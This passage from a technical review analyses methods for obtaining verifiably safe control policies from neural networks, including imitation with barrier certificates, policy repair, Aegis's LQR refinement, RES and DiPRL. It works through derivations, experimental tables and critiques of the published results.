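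Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer can estimate tight bounds on disturbances by fitting a normal distribution to observed ones. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so any finite bound leaves some probability of a larger disturbance. The certificate also compares states at successive ticks, 0.01 seconds apart, and doesn't directly constrain the motion between them. That could matter for a fast system close to its limit, though it matters little for a slow system with a wide margin.

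None of these weaknesses comes from the teacher network. If the model and its bounds are correct and the certificate is numerically sound, the accepted program is safe even if the network performed badly.

### Repairing the demonstrations before imitation

Another approach corrects the teacher's behaviour before the student copies it. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a neural policy with a safety controller that uses a model to predict several steps ahead. If the network's next command would leave no safe way to continue, the safety controller replaces it. The simplest repair records runs of the combined system, trains the network on the recorded states and commands, and repeats until the safety controller no longer intervenes. The student has the same architecture as the teacher but learns from safe runs.

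This can make the network perform much worse, because the safety controller accounts only for safety. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a stage in which they slightly shift the states and commands of the safe runs, bringing the commands as close as possible to the original network's while keeping every state safe. They then train the network on the shifted runs and repeat the process. Like Zhu and colleagues, they want the safe policy closest to the original, but they apply the safety constraint to the training data instead of the finished student.

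In the first test, a car has to climb out of a valley. The original network reached the top in 83.8 steps on average, but it always broke a newly imposed speed limit. The simple repair took 89.3 steps, and the repair that stayed close to the original took 84.9. Neither repaired version broke the limit in the reported runs.

The second test was a roundabout in a driving simulator, with a patch of ice that the network had not met in training. The target speed was 8 metres per second:

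| Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Network with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

On the ice, the original network slid out of its lane and stayed out, while both repaired networks returned to it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the network that had only been repaired still steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the lane boundary. The network that had also been kept close to the original stayed in its lane. Imitating the original helped here because the original drove well everywhere except on the ice.

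Repair also reduced computing time. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to check a command, which was too slow for a car that needed a new one every 0.03 seconds. The network took 0.0003 seconds.

But this method doesn't prove that the network is safe in all states. It stops when the safety controller doesn't intervene in a batch of sample runs, 20 for the car in the valley and 10 for the roundabout. Even after 20 clean runs, the failure rate could be up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The network could also act unsafely in states that its safe training data doesn't cover. A later paper, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), trains a neural policy together with a neural barrier function and retrains both on the violations that a monitor detects during operation.

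*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, which uses a verifier to guide repairs. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and issue one fixed command in each. The verifier follows the whole starting set forward, including the motion between ticks. If a cell leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different command there. If no command helps, the mistake came earlier, so ReachECO goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It then changes only the commands in the cells concerned.

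This procedure always terminates, though it may end without an answer, and any controller it certifies is safe in the model. It succeeded on three test problems: cruise control, docking and driving. A linear policy doesn't allow such local repairs, because changing one coefficient changes the command in almost every state.

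## Refining a linear policy by reward instead of resemblance

Aegis uses the environment's reward to decide how to change an unsafe linear policy's coefficients. Shi and colleagues designed it to produce the policy without running the neural network at all. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate a linear model of the system from small experiments in a simulator.
2. Compute a first linear policy from the model with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).
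3. Compute the set of all starting states from which this policy keeps the model safe forever.
4. Stop if the set contains every allowed start.
5. Otherwise, take allowed starts outside the set as counterexamples, run the policy from them, and adjust its coefficients by reward.
6. Return to step 3.

Aegis uses the network only afterwards, to decide how far the network's commands may differ from the linear policy's before the linear policy takes over. Including that stage, synthesis took an average of 112 seconds over eight systems, compared with 337 seconds for the method of Zhu and colleagues. Aegis's time also stayed fairly constant from the smallest networks to ones about 17 times larger, while the other method's time grew considerably. This growth is more likely to come from running the network than from harder constraint solving, the cause Shi and colleagues give. Imitation has to compute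 the network's command in every state the search visits, and Zhu and colleagues report that these queries took most of the synthesis time on their simpler systems.

### Estimating the dynamics

Aegis approximates the rate of change of the state by a linear function, f(s, u) ≈ As + Bu. Each entry of the matrix A describes how strongly one state variable affects the rate of change of another. To estimate it, the algorithm moves a single variable slightly up and slightly down from a reference state s₀, with the command held at u₀, and compares the results:

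Aᵢⱼ ≈ (fᵢ(s₀ + εeⱼ, u₀) − fᵢ(s₀ − εeⱼ, u₀)) / 2ε

Here eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and ε is a small number. The entries of B come from varying the command in the same way. The pendulum has two state variables and one command, so six evaluations of f are enough.

Shi and colleagues set ε to 1.49 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is practical only in a simulator. On a real machine, dividing by 2ε would turn an error of 0.001 in one measured rate of change into an error of more than three million. An engineer without a simulator would have to fit A and B to recorded runs instead.

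The estimate also depends on the reference state. Consider the system ẋ = 0.5x³ + u, used earlier to show the limits of cloning. The cubic term is almost flat near x = 0, so the estimated model there is ẋ = u. Near x = 2 the term's slope is 6, and the model becomes ẋ = 6x + u.

In theory the reference state should be an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. But an engineer may not know the equilibrium, so Aegis uses a randomly chosen allowed starting state. To test this choice, Shi and colleagues ran each system for 5,000 steps with the true dynamics and with the estimated ones. The average error was 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ with random reference states and 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with true equilibria. The largest error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, for the quadcopter.

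These errors are tiny, but they are averages over long runs. The systems typically settle within a few dozen steps, so if the test runs did too, nearly all of the 5,000 states were close to the target, where a linear model is most accurate. A safety proof depends instead on the largest error anywhere in the region, especially near its edges.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

LQR computes the linear policy that minimises the total cost

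J = Σ (sₜᵀQsₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

over an unlimited run. The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for large commands. This cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so LQR is also a way of optimising a policy for reward, in the special case of linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The engineer has to choose Q and R.

The derivation starts from the guess that the lowest possible cost from state s has the form sᵀPs, for some unknown matrix P. The best command minimises the cost of the current step plus the lowest possible cost from the next state. With Ã = I + AΔt and B̃ = BΔt, the next state is Ãs + B̃u. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Ks, where

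K = (R + B̃ᵀPB̃)⁻¹B̃ᵀPÃ

P must then satisfy the Riccati equation

P = Q + ÃᵀPÃ − ÃᵀPB̃(R + B̃ᵀPB̃)⁻¹B̃ᵀPÃ

A computer can solve this by starting from any reasonable P, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result until it stops changing.

The one-variable system x' = 1.2x + u is simple enough to solve by hand. With Q = R = 1, the policy has to minimise

x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)²

where p is the single number that replaces P. The derivative is zero when u = −kx with k = 1.2p/(1 + p). Substituting this back gives p = 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p), which simplifies to

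p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0

The positive solution is p ≈ 1.952, so k ≈ 0.794. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.794 ≈ 0.406, and the state moves steadily towards zero from every start up to 0.8. The calculation uses only the dynamics and the cost, so the earlier teacher, which did nothing beyond 0.5, does not affect it.

| How k was chosen | k | Factor per step | Total cost from x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
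| DAgger with the faulty teacher | 0.13 | 1.07 | grows without limit |
| Closeness to the teacher, with a penalty for unsafe states | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.335 |
| Teacher's rule near zero, used everywhere | 1 | 0.2 | 1.333 |
| LQR | 0.794 | 0.406 | 1.249 |

LQR necessarily has the lowest cost in the table because it minimises that cost. The more important difference is between the first row and the others. Combining closeness to the same teacher with a safety penalty also produced a safe policy, so removing the teacher is not the only way to avoid its fault.

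This system makes LQR look safer than it is in general. Whatever positive weights the engineer chooses, k lies between about 0.37 and 1.2, well inside the safe range of 0.2 to 2.2. A stable linear policy for a single variable shrinks the state at every step, so the state can't leave an interval centred on the target. With two or more variables, stability no longer guarantees that the state stays within its bounds, as the earlier example with the box showed.

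### Computing which starts are safe

Aegis checks the policy by computing its *maximal output admissible set*, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop never breaks its limits. The closed loop multiplies the state by a fixed matrix M at each step, so the state after t steps is Mᵗs. Suppose the limits are linear inequalities of the form Dᵢs ≤ dᵢ, such as "the angle is at most 30°". The requirement that the system obeys a limit at step t is then

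DᵢMᵗs ≤ dᵢ

which is still a linear inequality in the starting state s. The starts that stay within the limits for the first t steps therefore form a region with flat sides, and each further step can only cut pieces off it.

To check whether the next step cuts off any of the current region, a computer finds, for each limit, the start in the region that comes closest to breaking it or breaks it by the most. This is a linear programming problem, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. If these worst starts obey all the limits at the next step, the calculation is finished. Every state in the region then leads to a state in the region, so the region is an inductive invariant and the proof covers unlimited time.

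The stable but unsafe matrix from the first section, M = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], shows how this works. Call the two variables x and y, with both limited to between −2 and 2. The second variable halves at each step, so only the first can cause trouble:

| Step | First variable at that step | Largest value in the region so far | Effect of the limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x + 2y | 5 | cuts the region |
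| 2 | 0.25x + 2y | 2.5 | cuts the region again |
| 3 | 0.125x + 1.5y | 1.625 | cuts nothing |

The calculation stops at step 3. The maximal set contains every state for which x, 0.5x + 2y and 0.25x + 2y all lie between −2 and 2. The start (1, 1), which left the box on its first step, is outside the set because 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which exceeds 2. Every start with both variables between −0.8 and 0.8 is inside.

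If the closed loop is stable and the limits surround the target on all sides, the calculation always ends, because after enough steps every state in the region has moved too close to the target to break a limit. Otherwise it may go on forever, in which case Aegis stops without a result. Shi and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

The next step is to check whether the maximal set contains the whole starting set. If the starting set is a box, a computer only has to test the box's corners. The maximal set has flat sides and no dents, so it contains the whole box if it contains every corner. In the pendulum example, the counterexample is one of these corners.

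Aegis's answer is exact for the linear model, an advantage over barrier certificates. A policy without a certificate may still be safe, as the Duffing example showed. But in Aegis, a starting state outside the maximal set leads the model into an unsafe state, and the calculation identifies which limit the model breaks and when.

This may help explain why Aegis found a single formula for each of its own versions of the quadcopter, CartPole and the four-car platoon, while the programs of Zhu and colleagues needed more than one for each. But Aegis proves safety only for a linear model, which is easier, so its results don't show that one formula would have passed Zhu and colleagues' test.

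### The pendulum example

Shi and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with the Segway version of the pendulum. Their estimated model is

η̇ = 1.9027η − ω + u

ω̇ = η

and LQR gives the policy u = −1.9018η + 0.9998ω. They report that the start with an angle of 20° and an angular velocity of 20° per second lies outside this policy's maximal set. After several rounds of refinement, the policy is u = −1.9126η + 0.9889ω, and its maximal set covers every allowed start.

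Refinement changes the policy very little. At the corner start, with everything in degrees, the first policy's command is −18.04 and the refined policy's is −18.47, a difference of 2.4 per cent. A change this small could make the policy succeed from a start where it had only just failed, but not from one where it had failed by a wide margin.

This account doesn't match the published numbers. If the two equations give rates of change, as the paper states, the near-cancellation noted earlier applies to both policies and keeps η near 20. Meanwhile ω rises by about 20 per second and passes its limit of 30 after half a second, so the refined policy also fails from the corner. On this reading, the first policy is also very slightly unstable, although an LQR policy with a positive penalty on every variable can't be unstable.

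The first policy's coefficients do match an LQR calculation with Q equal to the identity matrix and R = 0.0005 if the right-hand sides give the next state instead of the state's rate of change. But then η drops almost to zero after one step, ω takes the old value of η and drops a step later, and no trajectory from an allowed starting state comes near the limits. The first policy would have been safe before any refinement. The example shows the order of the method's steps clearly, but it is poor evidence that refinement made an unsafe policy safe.

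### What the refinement rule measures

Shi and colleagues justify the use of reward by noting that reward functions usually encourage a system to stay in safe states and penalise it for entering unsafe ones. Whether that information reaches the coefficients depends on the update rule. At each step of a run from a counterexample, the rule takes the current state s and the policy's command c = −Ks. It then computes two alternative commands, c₊ = −(K + ε)s and c₋ = −(K − ε)s, and scores them:

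D₊ = −(c₊ − c) + r(s, c₊)

D₋ = −(c₋ − c) + r(s, c₋)

The update is K ← K + αΔ, where Δ = (D₊ − D₋)/2ε and α is the learning rate.

The first term in each score measures the difference between the alternative command and the current one. If ε is a single number added to every coefficient, then c₊ − c equals −ε times the sum of the state variables, and c₋ − c is the same with the opposite sign. After the division by 2ε, the contribution to Δ is simply

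s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

whatever the reward function is. This sum adds quantities with different units, such as an angle and an angular velocity. It also has opposite signs at mirrored states. A linear policy without a constant, under symmetric limits, fails from (20, 20) exactly when it fails from (−20, −20), and both failures call for the same correction. But this term raises the entries of K at one corner and lowers them at the other.

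The term resembles the closeness score of Zhu and colleagues, but uses the linear policy's own command in place of the network's. If it used the size of the difference, as their score does, it would cancel out, because the two alternatives are equally far from the current command.

The reward term has a different problem. The rule computes both rewards at the same state s, and the simulation continues with the unchanged policy, so neither alternative command is ever carried out. A penalty for being in an unsafe state is therefore the same in r(s, c₊) and r(s, c₋), and cancels when the rule subtracts one from the other. This leaves only the reward's direct dependence on the command, which is often a penalty for effort.

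The one-variable system makes this concrete. Take the unsafe policy k = 0.1, which multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step, and the reward −(x² + u²). A useful rule would increase k. The table gives each term's contribution to Δ at two mirrored states, followed by what the reward would contribute if it scored the state after the command instead of the one before it:

| State | Command-difference term | Reward term | Total | Reward term using the next state |
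|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.128 | +0.672 | +1.28 |
| x = −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.128 | −0.928 | +1.28 |

The printed reward term lowers k at both states because it penalizes smaller commands less and ignores their consequences. The command-difference term reverses this decrease at x = 0.8 and adds to it at x = −0.8. If the rule used the reward at the next state, it would correctly increase k in both cases.

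This may be how the program works. Many simulators compute the reward only after carrying out the command, so r(s, c) in the code may depend on the next state, although the paper defines it as a function of the current state and command. The printed rule also probably has at least one misprint, since it multiplies the rate of change by the step number t where it should use the length of a step, Δt. Shi and colleagues have released their code, which would show what the program computes.

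ε appears to be a single number, because both of the pendulum's coefficients fell by 0.01081904, as they would if each update added the same amount to every entry of K. If so, the refinement moves along only one line through the space of possible policies. It could make the pendulum policy push harder against η only by changing its response to ω by the same amount. The four-car platoon's policy has 28 coefficients, one for each pairing of its seven inputs and four commands, and a safe combination may well lie off that line.

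The search that Zhu and colleagues use avoids these problems because it compares scores over whole runs. A change that keeps the system out of the unsafe region improves the score, even if its benefit appears many steps later. An engineer could keep the same update rule but score each run by total reward instead of closeness to the network. This would resemble the random search that Mania and colleagues used for simulated robots.

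Aegis stops only when the maximal set covers every allowed start, so a weak update rule could slow the loop or prevent it from finishing, but it would not make an accepted policy unsafe. Shi and colleagues call the loop "conditionally complete", meaning that it delivers a verified policy if it converges and each maximal set is computable, but they do not prove that it converges.

### What the ablation isolates

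To test whether refinement matters, Shi and colleagues removed it and used the LQR policy as it was. They still chose the best threshold for switching from the network to the linear policy. Averaged over the eight systems, the outcomes were:

| Set-up | Unsafe runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 79 |
| Network with the unrefined LQR policy | 43 |
| Network with the refined policy | 0 |

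These are failures of the network and linear policy working together, so 43 isn't the failure rate of LQR on its own. An unsafe run could begin with a bad network command that the threshold lets through or with a bad LQR command. The average also hides differences between systems, and LQR may have been adequate on several and very poor on one or two.

The experiment is good evidence that the loop of checking and refining improves on LQR. It doesn't isolate the benefit of reward, because it included no version of Aegis that differed only in adjusting the coefficients by resemblance to the network. The method of Zhu and colleagues, which uses resemblance, also had no unsafe runs on any of the eight systems when Shi and colleagues tested it. But it also differs from Aegis in its starting policy, safety proof and rule for overriding the network, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect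 of imitation either.

Unsafe runs are also the wrong measure for comparing reward and resemblance. Both methods reject a policy until it passes a safety check, so a policy refined by resemblance, or even by random changes, would have to pass the same check. The choice of signal would affect how often the loop succeeds, how many rounds it takes and how well the final policy performs. A direct test would compare reward, resemblance and random changes on those measures, using the same initial LQR policies, model and verification. The ablation doesn't report those measures for alternative signals.

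Reward, like the teacher, is also an imperfect guide to safety. The unsafe networks were trained on the same environment reward, which evidently did not rule out unsafe behaviour. Aegis uses this reward only from starting states where the linear policy fails, which at least keeps the many easy starts from outweighing the difficult ones.

### Convex limits and linear models

Linear programming requires the safe set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe states passes only through safe states. Limits on angle, speed or distance from the lane centre satisfy this, but an obstacle in the middle of the road does not, because the car is safe on either side of it but not in between. An engineer could restrict the car to one side, but only if every allowed starting state is on that side.

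Shi and colleagues write that the barrier certificates of Zhu and colleagues have the same restriction, which appears to be a misunderstanding. In that method, the set of valid certificates is convex, but the safe region need not be. For example, the fourth-degree polynomial (x² − 4)² − 1 is at most zero on two separate intervals, one on each side of zero. Zhu and colleagues also found a verified program for a self-driving car after adding an obstacle for the car to avoid.

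Aegis also relies on its linear model being accurate, which is reasonable for a pendulum within the 30° limit. Gravity pulls in proportion to the sine of the angle, and a linear model built around the upright position overstates the pull by 2 per cent at 20° and 4.7 per cent at 30°. The proof can be wrong for a strongly nonlinear system.

Suppose an engineer applies the method to ẋ = 0.5x³ + u, with starting states between −2 and 2 and a safety limit of |x| ≤ 3. With x = 0 as the reference state, the estimated model is ẋ = u. LQR with unit weights and steps of 0.01 seconds gives u = −0.995x, and the maximal set is the entire interval from −3 to 3. Aegis would accept this policy at once. In the true system at x = 2, however, the cubic term adds 4 to ẋ and the policy subtracts only 1.99, so x grows until it passes the limit. With x = 2 as the reference state, LQR gives u ≈ −11.7x, which is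 safe from every allowed start. The method can therefore certify an unsafe policy or a safe one, depending on where the engineer estimates the dynamics.

Unlike the certificates of Zhu and colleagues, the maximal set is also computed as if the next state were exactly what the model predicts, with no allowance for disturbances or model errors. A system that starts on the edge of the set may reach a limit exactly, so even a tiny error could push it over. An engineer could compensate by proving safety for tighter limits than the real ones, if the model's error has a known bound.

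## Whether reward can replace the neural teacher

Aegis adjusts a linear policy by reward, but Zhu and colleagues had already tried to train one by reward and failed. They wanted a single formula that would keep the pendulum from falling while every command stayed strictly between −1 and 1, as a low-powered motor might require. Neither random search nor policy gradient methods, which estimate how the expected reward changes with each coefficient, worked despite many experiments with different learning rates and rewards. They quickly found a formula that respected the limit when they fitted it to a neural network instead.

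The limit makes the task harder because the policy must hold the pendulum up without ever pushing too hard. The earlier formula, −12.05η − 5.87ω, would break the limit at once. With angles in radians, its command is about −6.3 when the pendulum starts at 20° and 20° per second. A limit can also rule out most of the safe policies, as it does in the one-variable system x' = 1.2x + u. The policy u = −kx is safe there if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If the command can't exceed 0.2 and the system may start at x = 0.8, k must be between 0.2 and 0.25.

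A network can be built to keep its output within such a limit. Engineers often end a control network with the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the output of a linear formula is unbounded. If the pendulum network had this form, the commands used as targets in the search were already within range. Zhu and colleagues blame the failure on "undesirable overfitting" but don't explain what the policies overfitted to.

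This experiment is weak evidence against reward. Its description is one paragraph long, with no count of the attempts and no measure of how badly they failed. The successful search also penalised unsafe states, so it didn't rely on imitation alone. A linear policy for the pendulum has only two coefficients, so an engineer could try 200 values of each, simulate all 40,000 pairs from a few difficult starts, and probably find a policy that works, since one exists. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the training algorithms than against reward as a signal. Mania and colleagues' random search had already found strong linear policies for simulated robots from reward alone. But a grid search is infeasible for a policy with 28 coefficients, like the one for the four-car platoon, so the quality of the signal matters more in larger problems.

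### When the best reward goes to an unsafe policy

Even a perfect search only finds the policy with the highest reward, and that policy may not be safe. Suppose an engineer wants to save energy and sets the reward to −u². The highest possible total is zero, and a linear policy achieves it with k = 0. In the one-variable system, a state that starts at x = 0.8 then grows to 0.96 and then to 1.152, which is unsafe. This reward causes the same problem in any unstable system, because the best policy applies no control and the state drifts away.

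Nobody would use this reward by itself, but most control rewards include a penalty for effort, and its weight matters. With the reward −(qx² + u²), the linear-quadratic regulator minimises the total penalty over an infinite run. Any positive q then makes the penalty for a diverging state infinite, so the best k jumps from 0 at q = 0 to at least 0.37. Reinforcement learning usually works with runs of limited length. With q = 0.0001 and runs of 20 steps from x₀, the total penalty is 0.33x₀² for doing nothing and 0.44x₀² for the policy with k = 0.37, so training would favour doing nothing.

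Many simulators also end a run when it fails, which can make failing score better than staying safe. With the reward −(x² + 100u²), every step loses some reward, so a short run can lose less than a long one. Averaged over starts spread evenly up to 0.8, doing nothing loses about 2.3 before the run fails and stops, while the best policy that stays safe loses about 10. Adding a penalty of 10 for failing would reverse this order, but the engineer first has to notice the problem.

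Whether reward can find a policy that performs well without the teacher is a separate question from whether that policy is safe. Most research since 2019 has tested only performance.

### Training the program itself

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) removes the teacher by training a network small enough to rewrite as a program. A hidden unit that is off outputs zero, so once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is a weighted sum. The method, called RES, turns each unit into an if-then condition and each on-off pattern into a linear formula.

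In one example, a network with three hidden units receives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The inputs to the first two units are −1.35 and −0.30, so both output zero. The third unit computes x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 and outputs 1.75. The final layer multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, which gives 3.5. In every state where only the third unit is active, the network's output is therefore 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. Unlike distillation, this translation of the network into a linear formula is exact, so there is no imitation error.

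Training still uses a second, much larger network called a critic, which predicts the total future reward of each command. The training algorithm uses these predictions to work out how to change the command in each state. The critic thus provides the kind of state-by-state signal that makes a teacher useful, but it learns from reward, and the engineer discards it after training.

Orfanos and Lelis compared RES with two methods that imitate a network, VIPER and Neurally Directed Program Search, and with π-PRL, an earlier method that trains programs by reward. Programs and trees had at most six layers of conditions. The numbers are average rewards:

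| Task | VIPER (imitation) | Program search (imitation) | π-PRL (reward) | RES (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 771 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,763 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 335 | 340 | 366 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −147 | −145 | −137 |

The program search is a fairer comparison than VIPER for the two reward methods, π-PRL and RES, because its programs have the same form as theirs. In the full study, π-PRL scored higher than the program search on all eight tasks, and RES scored higher on seven. VIPER's low scores come partly from its type of tree, in which each branch ends in a fixed command. When Orfanos and Lelis replaced the fixed commands with linear formulas, VIPER's score on the walker rose from 771 to 4,600.

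The programs can be very simple. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a network with one hidden unit became a program that amounts to "accelerate in the direction you are already moving". This simplified version scored 92.2, above the 90 that counts as solving the task.

Larger networks are harder to translate into useful programs. A network with 32 units could have more than four billion branches, so Orfanos and Lelis kept only those that the network used during test runs, which left roughly 200 to 5,000. Dropping the rest hardly affects average reward, but it could affect safety, because the dropped branches cover unusual states. Orfanos and Lelis did not test how safe the programs were or how well people understood them.

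### Training policies for the verifier

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) presents a network designed to make proofs easier. The method divides the state space into boxes of equal size. The network receives only the edges of the box that contains the current state, and it outputs the coefficients of a linear formula, so the formula is the same throughout that box. The formula then computes the command from the exact state. Standard reinforcement learning can train the whole arrangement, because it still takes in a state and produces a command. After training, one query per box recovers every formula, so the verifier doesn't need to analyze the network.

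For a system with two state variables and four boxes, the four formulas were almost the same, ranging from −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂ to −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂. CartPole needed 16 boxes, while a policy with one fixed command per box would have needed 254.

The most telling case is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three commands, which needed only one box. The network therefore always receives the same input, so training it amounts to choosing 39 coefficients for a single linear policy. Tian and colleagues trained it with DDPG, a policy gradient method, and reached about the same reward as with an ordinary network. Even a fairly large linear policy can therefore be trained directly from reward, although this task did not have the strict command limit that Zhu and colleagues imposed on the pendulum.

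Tian and colleagues' tool, LinCon, verified all 26 of their test cases. Polar, a verifier for ordinary networks, verified 20, and Verisig 2.0 verified 9, partly because it can't handle the type of unit that 12 of the networks used. In one case with large networks, LinCon took 3.3 seconds, Polar 157 and Verisig 1,443. LinCon's time barely depended on the size of the network, because a linear policy had already replaced it. On the quadrotor, LinCon analyzed 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other tools completed two steps before a two-hour limit.

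Each tool analysed a policy trained for it, so some of the difference may come from the policies. The proofs cover only a limited number of steps. Verification comes after training, so the training algorithm doesn't use failed proofs to correct the policy.

### Turning a blend of programs into one program

A program's structure is harder to train than its numerical parameters, because a condition is either present or absent. π-PRL avoids this problem by training a blend of many programs at once. At each point in the program, it assigns some probability to issuing a command and some to adding another condition. It also makes the conditions soft, so a state near the boundary partly follows both branches. Training on reward can then adjust both the structure and the parameters gradually, but the engineer must eventually pick one program from the blend.

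This last step can ruin the policy. On a task in which the half-cheetah has to jump hurdles, the blend earned an average of 250, the program extracted from it −849, and the same program after further training −444. The source for these numbers is Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, who propose a method that makes the blend settle on one program during training. They add a penalty for its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

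H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible structure, and H is zero when only one remains. Extraction discards at most a fraction H of the blend. If keeping the wrong part lowers future reward by at most Δ at any state, the total loss is at most ΔH/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and H = 0.004, this bound is 0.4Δ. It covers only the discarded structures, not the change from soft conditions to hard ones.

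If the penalty is too strong early on, training settles on a poor program before trying better ones, so DiPRL adjusts the strength automatically. For CartPole, DiPRL found a single-condition program that pushes the cart right or left according to a weighted sum of the four state variables. This program earned the maximum score of 500.

Hu and colleagues compared DiPRL with VIPER, whose teacher was a network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

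| Task | PPO teacher | VIPER student | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant in a maze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

Imitation was better on the first two tasks, where the teacher was good and a small tree could follow it. On LunarLander and DoorKey the teacher was also good, but the student lost much of the teacher's performance. On the last two tasks the teacher had failed, and only the method without a teacher earned a positive reward. However, VIPER's conditions test one variable at a time and DiPRL's test weighted sums, so some of the difference may come from the type of program. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

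None of these scores measures safety. Hu and colleagues warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is easy to read, even when nobody has validated its behaviour.

### Letting a language model write the structure

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, divide the work between a language model and an evolution strategy. The language model writes a short program for the task, and the system replaces every number in the code with an adjustable parameter. The evolution strategy then makes random changes to these parameters for 100 rounds, keeping those that raise the simulated reward. The next prompt includes the best programs, which the model tries to improve.

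Language models are good at writing plausible control code but poor at choosing exact values. Adding a step to tune those values raised the average score from 533 to 591 on a pendulum, from 159 to 252 on a running robot, and from 34 to 153 on a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The versions with and without tuning had the same amount of time.

The pendulum task resembles the one where Zhu and colleagues failed, because its motor is very weak, producing at most a sixth of the torque needed to lift the rod from horizontal. The program that Bosio and colleagues found pushes at full strength in the direction of motion when the rod is more than about 28° from upright, which builds up energy over several swings. Closer to upright, it switches to a proportional-derivative formula. Reward alone was enough here, but the program isn't a single linear formula. The simulated motor also appears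 to cut off commands that are too large, whereas Zhu and colleagues required the formula itself to stay within the limit.

Bosio and colleagues compared their method only with a language model without the tuning step, so their results don't show how it would compare with imitation. Their rewards contain no safety term. In the pendulum task, the reward is one point for each step on which the pendulum is close to upright, however violently it got there. The code is short, but some of it has no effect. For example, the program that catches a ball in a cup checks whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true.

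### Rebuilding the teacher around the student

Reward and imitation can also take turns. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, present PROPEL, which starts from a program π and repeats two steps:

1. Keep the program fixed and train a network f by reward, so that the combined policy π(s) + λf(s) earns more. The number λ is small, so the network only adds a correction.
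2. Fit a new program to the combined policy by imitation, collecting states as DAgger does.

Reinforcement learning can improve the network smoothly, but not a program with if-then conditions. Imitation then turns the improvement back into a program. A fixed teacher may behave in ways that no short program can copy, but PROPEL's teacher is always the current program plus a small correction, which makes it easier to imitate.

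The main test was in the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. Verma and colleagues compared PROPEL with programs and decision trees fitted to a finished DDPG network. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a policy that crashed:

| Track | DDPG network | Programs and trees imitating it | PROPEL programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| E-Road | 28% | 28% | 4% |
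| Aalborg | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Ruudskogen | 68% | 68% | 16% |
| Alpine-2 | 92% | 92% | 16% |

Both the program and the tree students crashed exactly as often as their teachers on every track. This is some of the most direct evidence that imitation passes on failure in control. However, the teachers were networks that never learned to finish the track, so the result doesn't cover networks that drive well but have a rare fault.

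PROPEL's advantage could come from alternating between reward and imitation, or from its starting point, a simple hand-written controller that was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it also failed on several tracks, so the safe starting point explains part of the advantage.

The reward steps made the programs much faster. On G-Track, the hand-written controller took 313 seconds per lap, the PROPEL program 94, a program imitating the DDPG network 108, and the network itself 79. But the reward steps also introduced crashes. Between 4 and 16 per cent of the PROPEL programs crashed, while the hand-written controller had no crashes.

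The programs transferred to new tracks better than the networks did. Five tracks give 20 ways to train on one and test on another. The typical PROPEL program finished in 10 of these, and the typical network finished in 2.

### Allowing only safe programs

Anderson and colleagues took PROPEL's loop and added a proof to it. Their method, REVEL, keeps three things at every stage: a piecewise linear program, an inductive invariant that proves the program safe, and a network. The network chooses the command as long as every possible next state stays inside the invariant. Otherwise, the program takes over. Each round has three steps:

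1. Train a network to imitate the current safe program, so that the network starts from reasonable behaviour.
2. Improve the network by reward, with the program stepping in when necessary.
3. Fit a new program to the improved policy by imitation, considering only programs with a safety proof.

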